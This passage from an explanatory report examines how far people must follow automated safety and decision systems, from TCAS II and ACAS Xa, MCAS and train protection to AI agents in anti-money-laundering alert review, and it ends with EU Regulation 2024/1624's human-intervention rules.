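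Under Method B, nearly half of the responses are still too weak, missing, excessive or wrong. More time doesn't help much, since about 55% of responses are correct after twelve seconds under both methods. For commands to climb or descend rather than level off, Michalski and Drozdowski conclude that correct compliance never exceeded 33% under either method. Crews flew more than half of the strengthened and reversed commands incorrectly. There were only about 30 of those, but TCAS II issues them when its first solution is failing.

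Few of the encounters were close enough to show how dangerous non-compliance is. By Method A, four crews who correctly followed a command to descend passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of 407 feet, compared with 60 feet for two crews who did the opposite. These samples are tiny, but the difference is in the expected direction.

The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. The rarity of RAs may be part of the reason. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an article on the first edition, reports one RA per 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year might go eight years without one. Under Method B, airline crews responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 40% for business-jet crews. According to EUROCONTROL's guide, when crews ignore an RA or do the opposite, the main causes are misread displays, misheard announcements,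 deference to the controller and pilots' own judgement of the traffic.

Bad wording certainly caused some of the errors. Version 7.0 announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" when the pilot needed to climb or descend more slowly. A EUROCONTROL project found 15 cases in French airspace in 2004 and 2005 in which pilots did the opposite. Version 7.1 replaced that announcement with "Level off, level off", even though this sometimes requires a bigger change than the situation needs. When a person must act within five seconds, a slightly less precise command can be better if nobody misunderstands it.

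Poor compliance matters because, according to EUROCONTROL, the pilots' response is the most important single factor in how TCAS II performs. EUROCONTROL measures the system's benefit as a risk ratio, the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. The risk with the system includes collisions that it fails to prevent and collisions that it causes. One study put the ratio for TCAS II's logic at 4.9%, about a twentyfold reduction in risk, but this figure was calculated from models and covers only the logic.

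Airlines could learn more from their own flight recorders, which hold better data than radar. Drozdowski and Michalski note that airlines regularly assess their crews with recorder data but typically don't share the results. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add measures based on Method B to its data dashboard for participating airlines in 2025.

### Letting the autopilot fly the command

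Bainbridge objected to using people as "transducers", arguing that if a pilot's only task is to turn a computer's command into a movement of the controls, the autopilot could do it. Airbus has acted on a similar concern. Citing a EUROCONTROL finding that more than 40% of resolution advisories (RAs) are not followed correctly by crews, it promotes two functions that rely less on a quick human response.

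The first function lets the autopilot fly the RA. If the autopilot is on when the command comes, the crew can leave it on and check that the vertical speed reaches the required range, or fly by hand using the guidance on the display. The automatic manoeuvre starts within three to five seconds, and EUROCONTROL rates it as equal to or better than manual flying. All A350s and A380s have the function. In September 2021, about a third of A330s and about a third of A320-family aircraft were using it.

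This moves the flying of the manoeuvre from the control level "output binds the person" to "acts unless vetoed". The crew can now choose how to carry out the command but not whether to, because a pilot who switches the autopilot off must still fly the RA.

The other function prevents some RAs. Many RAs occur because an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude, and TCAS II has no data showing that the aircraft is about to level off. After a "Traffic, traffic" warning, the Airbus function reduces the vertical speed as the aircraft nears that altitude. Crews then have fewer needless RAs to follow, which might make them take the rest more seriously.

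### Commands computed by optimisation

ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS II, replaces hand-written rules with a table of costs. Its engineers describe an encounter by a few quantities: the time to closest approach, the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds and the command currently in force. They assign costs to bad outcomes, with a very high cost for a collision and lower ones for disturbing the crew or reversing a command. A computer then calculates the long-run cost of every action in every situation:

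cost(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × lowest cost(*s*′)

Here *s* is the present situation, *a* is an action such as "climb" or "no alert", and *c* is the immediate cost. *P* is the probability that the action leads to a new situation *s*′ a moment later, and the sum covers all possible new situations. The calculation can start at the moment of closest approach, when the outcome is known, and work backwards. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a Markov decision process and this method of solving it dynamic programming.

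Suppose a collision costs 1,000,000 points and an alert costs 500. If the chance of a collision is 0.03% without an alert and 0.01% with one, staying silent costs 300 points and alerting costs 600, so the system stays silent. If the chance without an alert rises to 0.1%, silence costs 1,000 points and the system alerts. (The real costs and probabilities are different and there are many more actions.)

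In flight, ACAS Xa estimates where both aircraft probably are, allowing for errors in its sensors. It looks up a penalty for each possible action at those positions, adds other penalties that depend on current conditions such as height, and chooses the action with the lowest total. Like TCAS II, it is not learned AI, and the same inputs always give the same output.

With ACAS Xa, people decide before the aircraft takes off how many needless alerts are worth accepting to prevent one collision, and they make that judgement explicit by setting numerical penalties. But the system's behaviour is harder to predict from its design than that of a system with a short list of rules. ACAS Xa omits some alerts that TCAS II would give and adds others. Its developers therefore rely heavily on simulating large numbers of artificial but realistic encounters.

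An optional extension, ACAS Xo, lets pilots override certain alerts in advance. A pilot approaching parallel runways could select the aircraft alongside and suppress alerts about it, while the system continued to protect against all others. The suppression would end automatically if a third aircraft became part of the conflict. Europe had no approved procedures for using ACAS Xo when EUROCONTROL published its guide in 2025.

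### Machines that take the controls

A fighter pilot who has lost consciousness can't follow a command. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It uses fixed logic to continually predict the aircraft's escape path and compare it with a stored map of the terrain. When the aircraft has almost run out of room to recover, the system rolls it upright, pulls up at about 5 *g*, and then returns control to the pilot. By the early 2020s the system had saved around ten aircraft, in several cases after the pilot had blacked out.

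The pilot can interrupt the recovery with a switch on the control stick, and can turn the system off. Its designers gave it three priorities, in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. It therefore waits so long to act that a conscious pilot who meant to pull up would normally have started already, so it rarely overrides a pilot who has the situation under control.

Like TCAS II, automatic emergency braking in cars estimates the time to a collision by dividing distance by closing speed. A radar or camera measures the distance to the obstacle. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car reaches a stationary lorry 20 metres ahead in about 1.4 seconds. On a dry road, hard braking would stop it in about 11 metres. The system typically warns the driver first and brakes if the driver does not respond.

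Under the United Nations rules that apply in Europe, the driver must be able to interrupt automatic braking, for example by pressing the accelerator hard. This is sensible because the system may mistake a shadow or a bridge for an obstacle, and stopping suddenly on a motorway can cause a crash. Many of these systems use AI trained to recognise pedestrians and vehicles in camera images, though fixed rules may still determine when to apply the brakes.

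Train protection leaves the driver much less freedom. The European Train Control System uses fixed logic to calculate the train's maximum permitted speed at each moment from the distance to the next stopping point. A train travelling at 160 kilometres an hour and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop. If the driver exceeds the permitted speed, the system warns them and then brakes. The driver cannot cancel an emergency brake application just because they disagree with it.

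A train driver sometimes has to pass a stop signal, for instance because the signal has failed. The driver must first get permission from the signaller, then select an override and proceed at low speed. Requiring permission is tolerable because a stationary train is usually safe while the driver waits, whereas a pilot seconds from a collision has no time to ask.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, a fixed-logic function on the Boeing 737 MAX, shows how an automatic safety system can itself become dangerous. Boeing added MCAS because the new engines changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

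On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor gave a faulty reading. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times with switches on the control column, but it kept activating again after they stopped. The aircraft crashed into the sea. In March 2019, another faulty reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. That crew cut the power to the stabiliser, as the emergency procedure required, but at their speed the hand wheel for moving it was extremely hard to turn. The two crashes killed 346 people.

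MCAS failed several of the conditions for requiring a person to follow a machine. Nobody could easily tell that it was acting outside its proper range, because it read only one of the aircraft's two sensors instead of comparing them. Its worst error was irreversible. Boeing had not shown that the machine and crew together worked in the situations they would actually face. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds, but in the real aircraft the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings at the same time.

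Boeing had also left MCAS out of airline pilots' manuals before the first crash. The Lion Air pilots could override each movement, but they had no reason to know that the system causing it existed. TCAS II, by contrast, announces each command aloud, and crews train for it.

The redesigned MCAS has the same purpose as the original but less authority. It compares both sensors and doesn't activate if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The US regulator allowed the aircraft to fly passengers again in November 2020.

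### Driverless cars and their remote staff

Driverless taxis use learned AI for much of their perception and planning, and they reverse the usual roles by having a person advise the machine. When a Waymo car can't interpret something, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to a remote employee. The employee sees the car's camera images and might answer that the left lane is open or suggest a path around the obstruction. Waymo says that these answers are advice and that the car's software remains in control and can reject them.

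In remote driving, unlike remote advice, a person steers the car from a distance. A poor connection is dangerous because the picture may reach the driver late and the steering command may reach the car even later. With remote advice, the car can keep avoiding pedestrians by itself while it waits for an answer.

None of the five control levels describes a person who advises a machine, so Chiodo and colleagues' test is more useful here. If different answers can lead the car to do different things, the car has made a real query and the employee shares in the decision. Suppose a car stops behind a school bus and asks whether the bus is letting children off. If the employee wrongly answers "no" and the car drives past, the employee has influenced the outcome without ever controlling the car.

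An investigator would therefore need a record of the question, the images the employee saw, the answer and what the software did with it. Without that record, the company could blame an employee who had a few seconds and a poor view, or the employee could blame software that did not have to follow the advice.

### Failure targets and authorised bypasses

Industrial plants make the authority of safety systems more explicit than roads do. If the pressure in a chemical reactor rises too high, an automatic system may shut a valve whatever the operator wants. IEC 61508, the general international standard for such systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industries, require engineers to set a target for how often the system may fail when the plant needs it. For systems that the plant needs no more than about once a year, there are four safety integrity levels (SILs):

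| Level | Average probability of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The target depends on the risk. If dangerous pressure occurs once in ten years and the company will accept an explosion no more than once in 5,000 years, the shutdown system may fail at most once in 500 demands. That is a probability of 0.002, which falls within SIL 2.

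A valve can stick without anybody noticing, so the result also depends on testing. If such hidden failures occur at a rate λ per year and staff test the system every *T* years, the average probability that it will fail when needed is roughly:

λ × *T* ÷ 2

With a rate of 0.004 a year and annual tests, that is 0.002, just meeting the target. Testing every two years would double it.

Operators sometimes need to bypass a safety system, for example to repair a sensor while the plant keeps running. IEC 61511 requires authorisation for each bypass, a visible indication that it is active, and other measures to control the risk while it lasts. In practice, an operator requests the bypass in writing and someone else approves it for a limited time, which is a form of maker-checker. This formality is justified because bypassing the system for 1% of the year, or less than four days, without other protection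 raises the average probability of failure from 0.002 to about 0.012. The system then no longer meets SIL 2, even though its components work as well as before.

Aviation has a looser version of the same control. Aircraft can generally fly in Europe for up to ten days with TCAS II out of service, and in German airspace for three. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 1.4% had no working TCAS II. On another 0.6%, it was in a mode that gives traffic warnings but no RAs, and they believe most of those crews had selected it by mistake. An accidental bypass is worse than an authorised one because nobody knows to compensate for it.

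### Standards for learned AI in safety functions

These standards were developed for components whose failures engineers could analyse and software whose logic they could inspect. A learned model can behave exactly as its developers trained it to and still give a dangerous answer to an unfamiliar input. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

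ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing functional-safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. The report also separates uses in which AI makes a safety decision from uses in which it only helps to develop a system or has no influence on safety. It gives guidance but sets no requirements, which ISO and IEC have been developing TS 22440 to provide.

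The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) starts from how authority is divided between people and AI. Its 2024 guidance has three levels: AI that assists a person, AI that works in a team with a person, and more autonomous AI. The detailed guidance covers only the first two levels, and only models that don't keep learning in service. Late in 2025, EASA proposed more formal material on making AI trustworthy, as a step towards rules for particular areas of aviation.

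A common proposal is to put a simple fixed-logic system around the learned model. The model might control a machine in normal conditions while the simpler system monitors a few hard limits and takes over if the model crosses one. Engineers can then assign the failure target to the simpler system. This works when engineers can state the limit in advance, such as a maximum pressure or a minimum distance from the ground. It helps less when the danger is a misidentified pedestrian, because the simpler system would have to recognise the pedestrian too.

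Otherwise, developers have to show statistically that the model is good enough. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000, the boundary of SIL 3, therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. The tests must resemble the situations that the model will meet, and developers may have to repeat them after retraining it.

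## Money-laundering detection: where the machine's output binds the analyst

A bank seldom learns which of its customers were laundering money, so it cannot test its monitoring software the way engineers test a shutdown valve, by raising the pressure and watching whether the valve closes. It must still decide how much authority to give the software at several points between a customer's payment and a report to the authorities.

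### From a payment to a report

The US Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) divides the monitoring and reporting of suspicious activity into five parts that depend on one another: identifying unusual activity, managing alerts, deciding whether to report, filing the report, and monitoring activity that continues afterwards. The machine's output binds the analyst mostly in the first two.

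An imaginary florist's account normally receives about £6,000 a month from card sales. In March, 23 people who have never paid the shop before send it £41,000 between them. Within a day, nearly all of it goes to a company abroad.

To detect anything, the software needs the payments, the account's history, and what the florist told the bank about the business. If the bank keeps foreign transfers in a separate system that the software doesn't read, the £41,000 will seem to have stayed in the account. This gap limits everyone later in the process, and they may not know it exists.

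The next step is to apply rules and scores. A fixed rule might look for accounts that receive more than five times their monthly average and send most of it on within 48 hours. A learned model combines many such measurements into a single score, say 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score doesn't bind anyone until the bank sets a threshold. The florist's account becomes an alert if the threshold is 0.90, but if it is 0.95, no analyst will look at the account.

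Once the alert exists, a first-line analyst has to work it and can't swap it for a customer who looks more suspicious. The analyst compares the payments with the florist's history, then either closes the alert with a written reason or escalates it. At many banks the analyst is free to choose, although the software has already selected most of the facts on the screen. (Mother's Day, which usually falls in March in Britain, would explain a rise in sales but not why the money went abroad.)

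A second-line investigator spends longer on an escalated case and may ask the florist for invoices. The first analyst's opinion doesn't bind the investigator, but they receive only what the first line passes on.

Finally, a reporting officer decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). The alert doesn't settle this. NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators' New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) explains, for example, that a US bank must report cash transactions that seem designed to avoid the reporting threshold only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that purpose. If the bank keeps reporting the same customer, FFIEC expects it to have procedures for escalating the matter and considering whether to close the account. The florist takes no part in any of these decisions, despite being affected by them.

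Analysts must therefore work the alerts the software raises, and they can't work the cases it passes over or closes. They notice the first constraint because alerts fill their day, but not the second, because those cases never reach them.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, of whom 0.1% are doing something suspicious. Its software flags 80% of the suspicious customers and 2% of the innocent ones.

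| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,078 | 97,922 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 2,078 alerts are real, or 3.8%. In general, if *p* is the share of customers who are suspicious, *d* the share of those that the software detects, and *f* the share of innocent customers that it flags, the share of alerts that are real is:

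*p·d* ÷ (*p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

Most alerts in this example are false because innocent customers outnumber launderers by 999 to 1, not because the software is especially bad. Even a small error rate among so many innocent customers produces far more alerts than the launderers do. Detecting every launderer would raise the share of real alerts only to 4.8%. For half of the alerts to be real, the bank would have to cut its false alarms from 2% of innocent customers to 0.08%.

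If each alert takes half an hour, the queue takes 1,039 hours, and analysts spend 999 of those on innocent people. That is 13 hours for every suspicious customer in the queue. An analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 96% of the time, which makes it hard for analysts to stay attentive and for managers to spot someone who has stopped trying.

### How banks come to close alerts automatically

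A bank with too many false alerts could hire more analysts, but this is expensive. Banks commonly assign up to 10–15% of their staff to checking customers and detecting money laundering, according to McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*. The bank could instead raise the alert threshold until its current team can handle the queue, but the FFIEC discourages setting the volume of alerts solely to suit existing staffing.

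The remaining option is to keep raising the alerts and let a machine close some of them. Managers have another reason to like this option. The consultancy EY observes that banks often measure financial-crime teams by alerts closed, cases completed and reductions in the backlog. A model that closes alerts improves all three measures, even if it closes the wrong alerts.

Automatic filtering was in use before the current generation of AI. Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, interviewed staff at three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. One bank ran a learned model on the output of its fixed rules as "noise reduction", to remove false positives before analysts saw them. Its analysts generally didn't assess the quality of the model's output, because separate quality-assurance staff did that. The bank reported that its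 models reduced both false positives and false negatives.

In the example above, suppose a filter closes 60% of the false alerts and wrongly closes 5% of the real ones. The queue shrinks from 2,078 alerts to 875, and the work from 1,039 hours to about 440. The share of alerts that are real more than doubles, to 8.7%. But four suspicious customers now go uninvestigated, in addition to the 20 who never raised an alert.

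Those four are among 1,203 closed alerts, or about one in 300. A manager who reread 100 of them would probably find nothing wrong and might conclude that the filter was safe. Automatic closure at least leaves a list that someone can sample, whereas a customer below the threshold may leave no record beyond the ordinary account history.

AI agents, which are language models that can look up information and carry out several steps on their own, extend this from filtering to the review itself. The vendor Bretton AI (2026) describes an arrangement in which its agents complete first-line reviews and people investigate the escalated cases. The agents' decisions then bind the second-line investigator, who never sees the cases that the agents close.

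### Why a bank rarely learns the truth

A SAR records a suspicion, and the bank may never hear whether the suspicion was correct. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) reports that firms in Denmark filed more than 80,000 reports in 2023 and that the authorities followed up fewer than half. Even a follow-up may end without a charge, because the money has moved abroad or the police have more urgent work.

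Banks hear even less about the cases they didn't report. If an analyst wrongly closes the florist's alert, the launderer has no reason to correct the mistake. Angelova and colleagues had to solve the same selection problem for bail, but it is harder for a bank because a successful launderer looks like any other customer, whereas a released defendant who commits a crime may be arrested.

Banks tend to train and test their models on analysts' earlier decisions, counting escalated alerts as suspicious and closed ones as innocent. Suppose analysts have been missing 30% of the launderers in their queue because they trust long-standing customers too readily. A model that copied them perfectly would miss the same 30%, and the bank's tests would show no errors. If the bank then used that model to close alerts, analysts would no longer review those alerts and so could not notice the habit.

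The training data also come mostly from cases the old rules flagged. If a kind of laundering never triggered a rule, the data contain no examples of it marked suspicious, and the bank may have labeled those transactions as normal.

The few outside estimates suggest that the whole system misses nearly all criminal money. McKinsey cites an Interpol estimate that the financial industry detects about 2% of global financial-crime flows. Axelsen and colleagues cite research estimating that authorities seize less than 1% of criminal money. Both figures are rough because nobody can count undetected laundering directly, but they make it hard to treat past decisions as a reliable standard for new software.

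### Can AI investigate an alert?

In December 2026 Bretton AI released L1 AML Bench, a test of first-line ("level 1" or L1) investigations. It gave 14 leading AI models 79 cases. To pass a case, a model had to make the right escalation decision and write an accurate record that a bank could defend. Randall reports that Gemini 4 Argon passed 43% of the cases, Gemini 4 Carbon 40%, Claude Opus 5.5 37%, GPT-6 Astra 34% and GPT-6.1 Sol 33%.

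To pass, a model had to match the human analysts' decision and meet the standard for reasoning and documentation. Across all the models, 65% of attempts matched the decision, but only 28% did both, so more than half of the attempts that reached the analysts' decision fell short on reasoning or documentation. A model can catch a launderer and still fail the documentation standard, so Randall misreads the pass rate in concluding that AI "catches less than half". But 65% is not impressive either, since tossing a coin would match the analysts half the time if the only choice is between closing and escalating.

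Complex cases were much harder. When ten or more other parties were involved, the average pass rate was 13%, and every model failed 24 of the 79 cases. For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of the wrong decisions came from poor judgement rather than errors in the data. This limits how much a bank can gain by checking a model's facts. In OpenAI's *AML Analysis with the Agents SDK on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a worked example for developers, a model proposes an assessment, ordinary code checks its claims against calculations, and a qualified person decides. The code would catch a mistake in adding up the florist's payments, but not a mistaken conclusion that they were for flowers.

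The kind of mistake a model makes more often matters for setting control levels. Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged harmless activity. If a bank made such a model's closures final, the model would have the most authority over the kind of decision it gets wrong most often.

Bretton AI has a commercial interest in the results, because low scores for general-purpose models help it sell its specialised service. Its *AI-native managed services for AML* offers to replace a bank's outsourced team within 60 days at half the price per case. However, another company's test had a similar result. Cove Labs, which evaluates AI models, tried models from four leading providers on 110 fraud scenarios written by experts. The best model got one in three risk ratings wrong, according to *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong* (O'Donoghue, 2026).

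### Agreement with analysts is not accuracy

The 65% figure measures how often the models agreed with analysts, who also make mistakes. If the analysts were right in 90% of cases, the models could have been right in anywhere from 55% to 75%. They would be at the low end if they repeated all the analysts' mistakes and added their own, and at the high end if they were right in every case the analysts got wrong.

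This makes agreement least useful for judging the best models. A model that was right every time would agree with these analysts in only 90% of cases, while one that copied all their mistakes would score 100%. A bank could still use disagreements to find cases to review, giving each one to an experienced investigator who doesn't know which answer came from the machine.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using cases whose answer they know from another source. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, used synthetic payments from PaySim, a simulator based on a real mobile-money service. PaySim labels every transaction as fraudulent or legitimate. The test concerned fraud, not laundering, but it compared two arrangements that a bank might consider for either purpose.

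In the first, a learned classifier gave each transaction a score from 0 to 1, and anything at 0.5 or above counted as fraud. In the second, an agent investigated the transaction and could overrule the classifier. The agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model well behind current ones. It could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and the main reasons for it, the links between accounts, and the most similar past cases. It answered "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate".

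Sharma tested the classifier and the agent on 60 transactions with uncertain scores, half of them fraudulent. The classifier got 43 right (71.7%) and the agent 39 (65.0%). The agent reversed the classifier's decision eight times and was right only twice. With so few reversals, chance could easily explain a split of six to two. All eight reversals cleared a transaction that the classifier had flagged, which is more worrying than the split.

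One of the eight reversals involved a cash-out transaction that sent 411,566.70 to an account that had received money from nine different senders. The classifier gave the transaction a score of 0.677. In its written explanation, the agent called this score "the strongest piece of evidence" and acknowledged that the nine senders could be suspicious. It then cleared it because the transaction was closer to the most similar legitimate case in the records than to the most similar fraudulent one. The transaction was fraudulent. The agent relied on the same comparison in all eight reversals and explained each one coherently, so an analyst who judged the work by how well it read would have had little reason to object.

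The agent also never escalated a case, although it could have escalated any of them. Sharma therefore tried a rule that sent a case to a person if the agent contradicted a fairly confident classifier score. The rule picked out two cases, both of which the agent had got wrong, but Sharma designed it after seeing the same 60 cases. It also depends on the agent and the classifier disagreeing, and they shared 15 of the agent's 21 errors, so nobody would have reviewed those 15.

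### Tracing stolen cryptocurrency

Public blockchains offer another way to establish which transfers were laundering, since anyone can trace the money afterwards. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 24 cryptocurrency security incidents between 2018 and 2025, with 5.05 million transfer records. Earlier studies had labelled the laundering transfers. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra started each case with a few known transfers, followed the funds through other accounts for up to 50 rounds of queries, and submitted the transfers it classified as relevant.

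On average, 81% of the transfers it submitted were relevant (precision), and it found 60% of all the relevant ones (recall). The results varied widely between cases. In the three largest, precision was above 85% but recall was below 2%.

The largest case was the theft from the exchange Bybit, with about 200,000 relevant transfers. The agent submitted 2,085 transfers, of which 94% were correct. An investigator who checked this list would find few errors, but could not tell from it that more than 197,000 relevant transfers were missing. The agent had reached only about 2% of the relevant transfers before it stopped, probably in part because it was limited to 50 rounds. An agent at a bank will also have a limit on time or cost.

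In a smaller case, BadgerDAO, the agent's searches returned all 189 relevant transfers, but it submitted only six transfers, and the only correct one was the one it had received as a clue. Some omissions were more reasonable, such as those in the Lendf.Me case, where 192 of the 193 relevant transfers that the agent saw but left out had a value of zero.

In the Bitpoint case, the agent made the opposite mistake and submitted too many transfers. It found 94% of the relevant ones, but more than 90% of those it submitted were unrelated to the labelled laundering. A bank working from such a list could end up questioning hundreds of innocent account holders.

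Software can bind an analyst by never raising a case. These results add that an agent can also do so by leaving out most of the evidence in a case the analyst is investigating. The analyst is formally free to decide everything, but works from whatever the agent included.

### What banks and their suppliers report

HSBC was an early large user of machine learning for transaction monitoring. Google Cloud's product page *Anti Money Laundering AI* states that the system detects nearly two to four times more confirmed suspicious activity and eliminates over 60% of false positives, "as measured by HSBC". Google published the figures and HSBC, its customer, measured them, so both had reasons to present the project well. "Confirmed" most likely means that the bank's own investigators agreed the activity was suspicious, since it can't mean that a court convicted someone in each case.

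Even so, if the new system really found two to four times as much and investigators kept the same standard, the older monitoring had been missing between half and three quarters of what the new system found. Analysts could have handled every alert correctly without discovering this.

Newer deployments use agents, and their published results are mostly time savings. First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), which has $34.6 billion in assets, uses agents from Nasdaq Verafin. According to Nasdaq Verafin's *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, the agents halved the time spent on sanctions alerts and on enhanced due diligence, the deeper checks that banks make on higher-risk customers. Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, reports the bank's claim more broadly, saying that the agents halved the time needed to research fraud, sanctions violations and money-laundering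 alerts.

Neither figure measures whether the decisions got better. Halving the time is a gain if the agents find the same facts faster, but it would be a loss if they found fewer facts and investigators stopped looking for the rest. FNBO also uses a separate generative AI tool for fraud cases. Pindrop's *How Fraud Assist Brought AI Efficiency to FNBO’s Fraud Case Investigation* reports a saving of 11 to 13 minutes a case, which implies a case used to take about half an hour. Pindrop also claims a 50% improvement in decision accuracy, but it credits this to signals from another of its products, and a relative improvement is hard to interpret without the starting accuracy.

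The same vendors describe agents with a wider role. Nasdaq Verafin's *From Automation to Intelligence* (2026) promotes agents that can automate entire investigative workflows, from reviewing alerts to gathering data. The same product may gather facts for an analyst under one setting and close the alert itself under another. A bank that has tested only the fact-gathering has little evidence about how well the product closes alerts.

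### Volume and consistency

The first argument for binding analysts to the machine's output is the amount of work. Axelsen and colleagues built a prototype system for a platform that trades digital collectibles and tested it on data from a large marketplace. Its rules raised 3,055,724 alerts from 816,227 transactions, partly because a single trade could trigger several alerts for both the buyer and the seller. No firm could have people review all of these. Reports add to the work, since regulatory benchmarks suggest that an average one takes about two hours and a complex one up to 21.

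The volume of transactions is a good reason to let software choose which ones people review. It is a weaker reason to make an analyst who has already opened a case follow the software's decision, because most of the work of overriding it is reading the file. If analysts cannot disagree, the bank pays them to read files and gains nothing from it.

Consistency is the other main argument. David Dawson, who runs FNBO's anti-money-laundering programme, argues that gathering information by hand from several systems gives investigators different starting points. The vendor Hawk makes a similar case for the agent it deployed across four business lines at Alviere, a financial-technology company. The agent takes the same steps for every alert, including gathering customer information, assessing the source of funds and investigating the other parties. This is fairer to customers, whose treatment shouldn't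 depend on which analyst opens their file.

But a machine can also repeat its mistakes consistently. Sharma's agent collected the same evidence in the same order in all 60 investigations, and all six of its wrong reversals came from wrongly relying on similar past cases. Twenty analysts with different habits would probably miss different launderers, but if a bank relies on one model, a launderer who gets past it can use the same method on every account.

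### Criminals who adapt and customers who lose accounts

If the software always closes alerts on accounts with a regular salary and a ten-year history, criminals have a reason to pay people for the use of such accounts. Analysts free to use their own judgment might notice the pattern after the fourth or fifth case, but not if they never receive the alerts.

Sharma's study shows on a small scale how a model can miss a pattern. Sharma planted rings of accounts that passed fraudulent payments between them. A classifier that used only the details of individual transactions caught 30 of the 39 planted payments in the test, while one that also used links between accounts caught all 39. The test was easier than real detection because the training data could include payments from the same rings. Even so, the nine missed payments raised no alarm, and the researcher could count them only because they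 were planted.

Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success increasingly depends more on recognising when not to trust machine-generated intelligence than on getting information faster. A bank can't use that skill if its analysts have to accept the output. It also can't assume they have it, because people in experiments often accepted wrong answers from AI.

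Customers can object that even good analysts escalate innocent people. In the earlier example, the bank had 80 real alerts and 1,998 false ones. Suppose its analysts correctly clear 95% of the innocent customers and escalate 90% of the suspicious ones. If the bank reports everyone they escalate, it reports 72 suspicious customers and about 100 innocent ones. Some of the innocent customers will have their payments delayed or lose their accounts, and a person without a bank account can struggle to receive wages or pay rent.

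Customers who are wrongly flagged can't easily appeal. In many countries a bank isn't allowed to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report, since a warning would help a real launderer. The customer may learn only that the bank is ending the relationship. Binding the analyst is easier to defend when someone else can hear the customer and reverse the result, but secrecy removes much of that protection. Whoever decides to restrict or close an account should therefore be free to reject the machine's output, even if the analyst who first escalated the case was not.

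A bank should therefore treat raising and closing alerts differently. Requiring analysts to work every alert takes time and exposes innocent customers to a review, but a person can still clear them. If a machine closes an alert for good, nobody checks the decision, and the tests above suggest that many current models err mostly by closing alerts that should stay open.

Some automatic closures are safe without relying on a model's judgement. One of the Dutch banks that Kuiper and colleagues studied used an algorithm to remove duplicate alerts. If the software closes the second of two identical alerts about the florist, an analyst still has to work the first. Closing an alert because the florist resembles customers whom earlier analysts cleared requires much better evidence, which the bank can't get from those analysts' decisions alone.

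## What the law and financial supervisors require of human decision-makers

The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), will let banks automate most decisions about suspected money laundering but require human involvement in a few. It entered into force on 9 July 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1624*, but banks do not have to apply it until 10 July 2027.

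### Decisions that need a person

Paragraph 5 of Article 76, *Processing of personal data*, allows banks to make decisions by automated processes, with or without AI, on three conditions:

- The system may use only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, meaning the checks on who customers are and what they do.
- Some decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate. These are decisions to start, refuse or maintain a business relationship, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction (one outside any continuing relationship), and to make due diligence more or less extensive.
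- Customers may obtain an explanation of a decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious activity report (SAR).

The list of decisions in the second condition leaves out most of what happens to an alert. The table applies the list to the imaginary bank described earlier and adds two decisions.

| Decision | Does Article 76(5) require human intervention? |
|---|---|
| Raise the alert | No |
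| Suppress (raise no alert) | No |
| Close the alert | No |
| Escalate the alert | No, unless this automatically makes due diligence more extensive |
| File a SAR | No, but other articles make the compliance officer responsible for reporting |
| Restrict the account | Unclear: the list omits a short hold on payments, but a long freeze may amount to ending the relationship |
| End the relationship | Yes |
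| Apply deeper or lighter checks | Yes |

The rule mainly protects customers from wrongful exclusion. It does much less to stop software from wrongly clearing a launderer, although the tests described earlier suggest that many models err in that direction. A bank that closes alerts automatically still has to detect and report suspicious activity, so it bears the legal risk for anything its software misses.

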